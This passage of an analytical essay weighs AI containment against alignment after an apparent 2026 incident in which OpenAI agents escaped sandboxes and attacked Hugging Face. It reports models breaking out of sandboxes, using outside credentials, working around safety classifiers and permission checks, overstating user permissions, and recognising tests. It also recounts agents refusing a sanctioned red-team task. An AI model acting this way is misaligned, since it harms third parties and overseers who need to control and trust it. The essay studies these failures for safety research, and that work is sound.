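| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages and reaching the internet |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI repairs the affected service and resumes its hacking tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
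| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the letter *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that its Astra model may have critical hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week training pause and a large training run on hold |

The bill has the clearest link to the attack. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a critical article in a Stanford student newspaper, quotes Representative Ted Lieu's press release, which cited the attack as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical". But Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that Lieu also presented the bill as a response to what he considered insufficient safeguards on two Anthropic models. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so some of the drafting may have started before it.

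The letter is weaker evidence. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures in one early count, asks the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. It doesn't mention the July attack. Anthropic linked its support to its own June research on AI systems that help build their successors, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. It seems unlikely that the organisers agreed the wording and gathered this support in the week after the disclosure.

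The attack may still have brought in signatures. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that recent events had shown alignment needed more resources than people had thought. But few signatories seem to have wanted an immediate halt. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and found that they wanted the option to slow down later.

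OpenAI's own pause has at least two causes. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 30 July, Altman had said that the attack forced the company to pause training. The attack probably caused both the restriction and the training pause, since they came before the announcement about Astra.

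The hold on OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run is harder to explain. In its August statement, OpenAI gave both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. It had already committed in its safety policy to pausing development of a model that reached the critical level. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". So OpenAI might have held the run even if the agents had never left their sandboxes.

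OpenAI's earlier response to the same kind of behaviour supports Kulveit more strongly. Staff noticed signs of it in May, June and early July, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. After the agents harmed another company, OpenAI paused training and called the incident a "warning shot". It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and expanded training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible.

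This comparison is more informative than most because the company and much of the technology stayed the same. But the later behaviour was also worse, and staff hadn't fully understood the earlier signs. Because of the alarm on 19 July, OpenAI began to stop the tests before it knew its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so an internal warning could lead to action once people understood how serious it was.

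If OpenAI's improved monitors had been running and had stopped the agents a day before the attack, Hugging Face would have been better off, but OpenAI might have made another repair and told nobody. In fact, Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and reported it to the police, so OpenAI would have found it hard to keep its role private. This case is probably the best evidence for Kulveit's view that successful containment can hide a lesson.

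The same events also support Greenblatt. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during testing. Those break-ins had breached containment, but the public learned nothing from them because nobody had recognised them. Outside investigators could explain the July attack in detail only because OpenAI had recorded what its agents wrote and did. Without those records, the public would have learned much less from the attack.

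### Do people draw the right lesson?

Even a public incident may not teach people much. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, argues that people met earlier signs of misalignment with a "collective shrug". After a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI system, people might blame criminals or demand a more capable AI for protection. The supplement compares this with COVID, after which governments did not ban the most dangerous virus research even though the pandemic might have come from a laboratory.

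The Hugging Face attack drew serious responses in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used it to argue for slowing AI development. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes his warning that a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the leading companies to agree on a common framework for pacing their work.

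But people also used the attack to support what they already wanted. According to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, by the writer Scott Alexander, Hugging Face used a freely available Chinese model after the attack to work out what had happened, but its chief executive promoted the idea that the model had defended the company. Alexander also criticises people who found the limited damage reassuring. He argues that the first incident of a new kind may be much milder than later ones.

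Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement draws a comparison with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, engineers could trace its probable causes to particular wires and materials and then change the design. AI developers usually can't trace a model's misbehaviour to its source this precisely. OpenAI did identify several likely causes in July, including training that had rewarded cheating. It knows which sandbox flaws it closed, but it has much less evidence that its new training removed the tendency to look for others.

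### How many people work on each approach?

The clearest evidence that containment was drawing people away from alignment would be counts over several years showing researchers moving from one to the other. Nobody seems to have published such counts, though one AI safety researcher has made a rough estimate for a single point in time.

| Group counted | Containment | Alignment | All technical safety work |
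|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time researchers at established organisations | about 40 | about 180 | about 750 |
| Also including less established independent researchers, fellows and university groups | about 100 | about 300 | about 1,500 |

By these figures, three to four and a half times as many people work on alignment as on containment. Even if everyone working on containment would otherwise have worked on alignment, alignment would have lost 18% of its possible staff by the narrower count and 25% by the wider one. The real loss is probably smaller, since some of these people would have gone into computer security or other kinds of safety research.

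The estimate is very rough. It comes from one person's judgement of what each group does, and more than 70% of researchers fall into neither category. Many of them study things that could serve both approaches, such as models' internal activity. If someone else counted one in ten of the 530 unassigned researchers at established organisations as working on containment, the containment total there would rise from 40 to 93.

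Headcounts also leave out computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The company could take this from alignment research, but the July incident seems to have led it to put more effort into both containment and alignment and to accept delays to its most advanced research. Kulveit expects containment to divert some resources from alignment, but doesn't think this is the main danger.

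## Are containment and alignment substitutes or complements?

If containment does draw people and computing power away from alignment, how much that matters depends on how each affects the value of the other. Economists call two goods substitutes if more of one makes the other less valuable, as with tea and coffee, and complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink.

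In the simplest model, containment and alignment are substitutes. The chance of harm is *m* × *c*, where *m* is the chance that an AI attempts something harmful in a given situation and *c* is the chance that containment then fails to stop it.

Cutting *m* by ten percentage points makes harm 0.1 points less likely if containment fails 1% of the time, and five points less likely if it fails half the time. Better containment therefore lowers the value of further alignment work. But if more capable models get past the safeguards more often, *c* rises and alignment becomes more valuable again.

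### Two models in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic has tested what its models do when a sandbox has a security hole. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The table uses these rates as *m*. The values of *c* are assumptions chosen to represent strong, moderate and weak containment.

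| Breaches per 1,000 scenarios | Containment fails 1% of the time | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (*m* = 39%) | 3.9 | 39 | 195 |
| Mythos 5.2 (*m* = 3.1%) | 0.31 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Breaches avoided by using Mythos 5.2 | 3.6 | 36 | 180 |

Using the better-behaved model, Mythos 5.2, instead of Mythos 5 prevents fifty times as many breaches under weak containment as under strong containment. Likewise, reducing containment's failure rate from 50% to 1% prevents 191 breaches with Mythos 5, but only 15 with Mythos 5.2.

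It still pays for a company to work on both alignment and containment, as long as the early improvements in each are cheaper than the later ones. Suppose that halving either *m* or *c* costs $1 million the first time and twice as much each time after that. Making harm 64 times less likely takes six halvings. Six halvings of *m* alone would cost $63 million, while three of each would cost $14 million.

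The scenarios are artificial. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test, in which a model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox with something useful outside it. The test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). The instructions may include urgency or a request to search for something, but never a request or permission to leave the sandbox. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the flawed one so that the model can't reach any real system. An ordinary customer's agent would meet such a temptation much less often, so 3.1% is not a rate of misbehaviour in everyday use.

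The value of *m* also depends on what counts as an attempt. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without a reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. A company that considers any attempt to leave the sandbox harmful would have to set *m* for the newer models at around seven to ten times 3.1%. All these rates could be too low if the models recognised that they were being tested, which cheema reports Mythos 5.2 often did in Anthropic's audits.

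Some safeguards change both numbers. Anthropic found that models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when their instructions described it and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. These instructions are part of the system around the model, but they work by lowering *m*, and only if the model is inclined to follow them. Anthropic also tried a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and an "auto mode" that checks each command before it runs. With all three measures, unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for five other models.

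For Mythos 5, that improvement is larger than the one Anthropic got by moving to a newer model. But zero cases in 1,700 scenarios would still be consistent with a true rate of almost 0.2%. Anthropic also warns that these measures can't replace configuring the sandbox properly.

### How better alignment affects containment

The calculation so far treats *m* and *c* as independent, but a change in one often changes the other.

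A company that trusts its model may give it more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says the company would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage an agent could do has grown with its abilities.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the document Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, calls it a paradox that the model was both the best-aligned Anthropic had released and the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. The risk was greater because the model could do more harm when it misbehaved, its methods were harder for people to follow, and its usefulness gave people a reason to supervise it less.

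In the table, replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 under strong containment cuts breaches from 3.9 to 0.31. If the company relaxed its safeguards because the new model behaved so well, and containment then failed 12.6% of the time instead of 1%, breaches would return to 3.9. Some of AISI's simulated escapes suggest that greater ability could also make containment fail more often, even with unchanged safeguards.

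Better alignment can also strengthen containment, because many overseers are AI models. Suppose an honest monitor misses 1% of harmful actions, while a misaligned monitor lets all of them through. If the agent misbehaves with probability *m*, and the monitor is independently misaligned with the same probability, then a harmful action gets past the monitor with probability *c* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × 1%.

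When *m* is 39%, containment fails 39.6% of the time, which gives about 154 breaches per 1,000 scenarios. When *m* is 3.1%, containment fails 4.1% of the time, which gives about 1.3 breaches per 1,000. Reducing misbehavior by a factor of about 13 therefore reduces breaches by a factor of about 120, because the agent misbehaves less often and its overseer also fails less often.

In this example, the monitor stops 60% of harmful attempts if the models behave like Mythos 5 and 96% if they behave like Mythos 5.2. Alignment and containment are therefore complements, at least in the proportion of harm the monitor prevents. The example overstates the effect, since a model that borrows a password to finish its own task won't necessarily cover for another model. But if the agent and its monitor share flaws, the monitor would stop fewer attempts than the formula implies.

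### How containment affects alignment

Developers can use the records that safeguards produce to find out what is wrong with a model. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks. Sometimes the model had overstated what the user had allowed. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These behaviors appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, so a short test before release might easily have missed them. The model seemed to be trying to finish its users' tasks, with no goal of its own.

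Records can also help developers after containment has failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. After finding a fourth in transcripts that search had missed, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used an automatic scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result relies on Claude's judgement of other Claude models, so this use of containment also depends on alignment.

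The company could then investigate why the models had acted as they did. In all four incidents, the model had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Fixing the connection would prevent a repeat of the same accident, while correcting the models' faults might also prevent accidents that nobody has thought of.

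Some people worry that containment could make models worse. The researcher whose headcounts appear in the previous section suggests that it might create an adversarial relationship between models and people. A reader described how this could happen if developers treat current models as untrusted opponents and accounts of this end up in the training data for later models. The later models could learn that an AI assistant is something people have to guard against, and one of them could act out that role by turning on people when it gets the opportunity.

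Another commenter replied that a model so easily influenced would be too fragile to be very useful, and that training mostly determines this kind of behaviour directly. The commenter added that any misalignment that did result would probably be theatrical and not very dangerous, and that developers had much easier remedies than giving up containment, such as being honest with their models and making clear how much they really suspect them. Others argued that a reasonable model would see the safeguards as a sensible precaution.

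The researcher was only partly convinced, because a capable model playing a brilliant schemer might do real harm, but did not think the worry justified abandoning containment.

Nobody in the exchange measured this effect, but we can use the simple model to estimate roughly how large it would have to be to cancel the benefit of containment. Suppose containment reduces *c* from 50% to 1% for a model with *m* at 3.1%. Even if the safeguards made the model so hostile that it attempted harm every time, breaches would still fall from 15.5 to 10 per 1,000 scenarios. If the safeguards only reduced *c* from 50% to 25%, a doubling of *m* would cancel the benefit. The worry is therefore most serious for weak safeguards that models find insulting, and for later models that inherit the hostility but can get past the safeguards.

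Good dispositions can also interfere with testing containment. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked several agents to find training data that would make a model misaligned without human reviewers noticing. After three days, a supervisor noticed that the work was going slowly. One agent had written in a shared notepad that it was uncomfortable evading safety monitoring, and the others had followed its example and refused to continue. Anthropic called this concerning. Most people would want a model to be reluctant to evade monitoring, but red teams need models willing to play the attacker.

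### How should people divide the effort?

In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, Leike distinguishes two purposes containment might serve. It could let a company use models it knows are not aligned well enough, and it could also protect the company in case its models are less aligned than it thinks.

Leike accepts containment only as protection, not as a way to use models that aren't aligned well enough. He sees the appeal of using such models, especially for alignment research. A contained model might invent better safeguards, which would make it safe to use a more capable model, and so on until the models had helped to solve alignment. But this plan depends on knowing how well the safeguards work, and Leike doubts anyone can measure that. For protection, a company can have a cheaper, more trusted model score each output for suspiciousness and reject those with high scores, which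 helps even if nobody knows exactly how much.

The *m* × *c* model supports this distinction, because overestimating the safeguards does much more damage when a company relies on them to make up for a badly behaved AI. Suppose a company believes containment fails 1% of the time when it really fails half the time. It would see 191 more breaches per 1,000 scenarios than it expected with Mythos 5, but 15 more with Mythos 5.2.

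Leike also wrote that containment added little at the time because models did not yet pose much risk from misalignment. The break-ins of 2026 have made that claim outdated, but his main conclusion, that developers should "build something that you can actually trust", doesn't depend on it. One reader agreed with the conclusion but expected companies to race ahead even if nobody had solved alignment. In that case somebody will use models that are not aligned well enough, and it would be better to have safeguards ready for them.

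The most specific proposal for dividing research effort is eight people on alignment for every one on containment. The researcher who made the headcounts proposed it, and most of its inputs are guesses. About four times as many people now work on alignment as on containment. The researcher expects useful ideas in containment to run out twice as fast, so containment is effectively only twice as neglected as alignment. But neglect aside, the researcher judges an additional person's work on containment to be about a quarter as valuable, mainly because the containment window is narrow and closes early. Together, these estimates make additional alignment work twice as valuable, so the ratio should double from 4:1 to 8:1. The extra people would come from other fields, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. The researcher said that being wrong by a factor of two would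 not be a serious mistake.

One commenter agreed that alignment deserved more people but proposed a ratio of three or four to one. AI companies already want models that behave well, for both commercial and safety reasons, so outsiders who work on alignment may only be adding to what the companies would do anyway. The researcher answered that the 8:1 ratio included the companies' own staff. If the companies' ratio were 16:1, outsiders doing the same amount of work would need a ratio of only about 5:1 to bring the total to 8:1.

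Another commenter preferred two or three to one, because containment helps with imperfect models long before anyone builds a model that could take over. If a model cheats in 10% of difficult cases, monitoring and repeated attempts might reduce that to 2%.

Others thought that progress in containment was easier to measure. When the researcher raised a worry like Leike's about what red teams miss, the reply was that a company can repeat its containment experiments on the model and software it is about to use, so much of the current work should go into preparing those tests. One reader even expected containment to keep working after alignment had stopped working. Training optimises directly for measures of good behaviour, so it may produce a model that scores well on them without behaving well. If developers don't use a monitor in training, it has to withstand only the model's own efforts to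 fool it.

Shlegeris wants containment to get a larger share of safety research, at least about 20%. In the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he argued that it was up to sceptics to show that people could safely ignore models that deliberately subvert their work. He also expected containment to reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, though he did not define the phrase.

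He had not worked out the 20% in detail. Doing so would require forecasting, for example, whether a scheming model's escape would push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control. He does not consider containment a complete plan.

The proposals differ more than they first appear to. Containment now has 5% to 6% of technical safety researchers. At an 8:1 ratio of alignment to containment researchers, alignment would need 40% to 48%, roughly double its present share. If containment had 20%, the same ratio would require 160% of all researchers to work on alignment, so the two figures are incompatible. At 3:1, containment could have 20% and alignment 60%, leaving 20% for everything else.

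Little evidence supports any of these numbers, and the right ratio probably changes with the models. The commenters who favour more containment seem right that the 8:1 calculation undervalues safeguards on today's models, which already misbehave but mostly can't do catastrophic harm. The case for shifting towards alignment gets stronger as *c* rises. But alignment research takes years, so developers can't wait until containment is failing before they start it.

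### What developers were doing in late 2026

The leading companies use both approaches and describe them as parts of one defence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses separately how likely misalignment is and how well the company could limit the harm. It considers it very unlikely that the company's models have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. It claims that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known, or if it is hidden and appears only in certain situations. For hidden misalignment that affects everything, it claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely".

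Anthropic therefore has the least confidence in containment in the case where it would need it most, so it has to rely more on the evidence that this case won't arise. The report also acknowledges that Anthropic's models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. Such a model could both hide its aims during testing and get past the monitors, so the estimates of *m* and *c* could both be too low.

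Anthropic's April risk report on Mythos Preview gave one overall assessment of alignment and another of monitoring and security. In August, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to 凤凰网, the company cited greater overall uncertainty about how its models behave in cybersecurity work. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with that rating, but complained that decisions about such ratings ultimately come down to "vibes".

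Outsiders have had limited means of checking these ratings. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. In November, OpenAI announced a closer arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four outside organisations, including METR, work on site and examine its models' alignment together with its safeguards and monitoring. This arrangement is better suited to finding a weakness that affects both alignment and containment.

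Some employees at AI companies have discussed keeping the most capable models internal. This would reduce misuse by outsiders, but the models would still work on the companies' own code and research. Anthropic denies that keeping a model internal makes it safe. It told Mills that its responsibility starts in training and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

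OpenAI has new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and it has also published rules that require stronger safeguards for more capable models. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which triggers stronger safeguards. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

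On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out which defences the company uses at each stage. During research, it contains models in sandboxes. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For public release, it adds protection against misuse. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools, because it learned from the July attack that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

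OpenAI also wants other companies to accept limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going past each agreed level of ability. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not decided where to set the threshold or how a company would pass. If the check covered only monitoring, a company could pass with a model that often misbehaved, as long as people could see it misbehaving.
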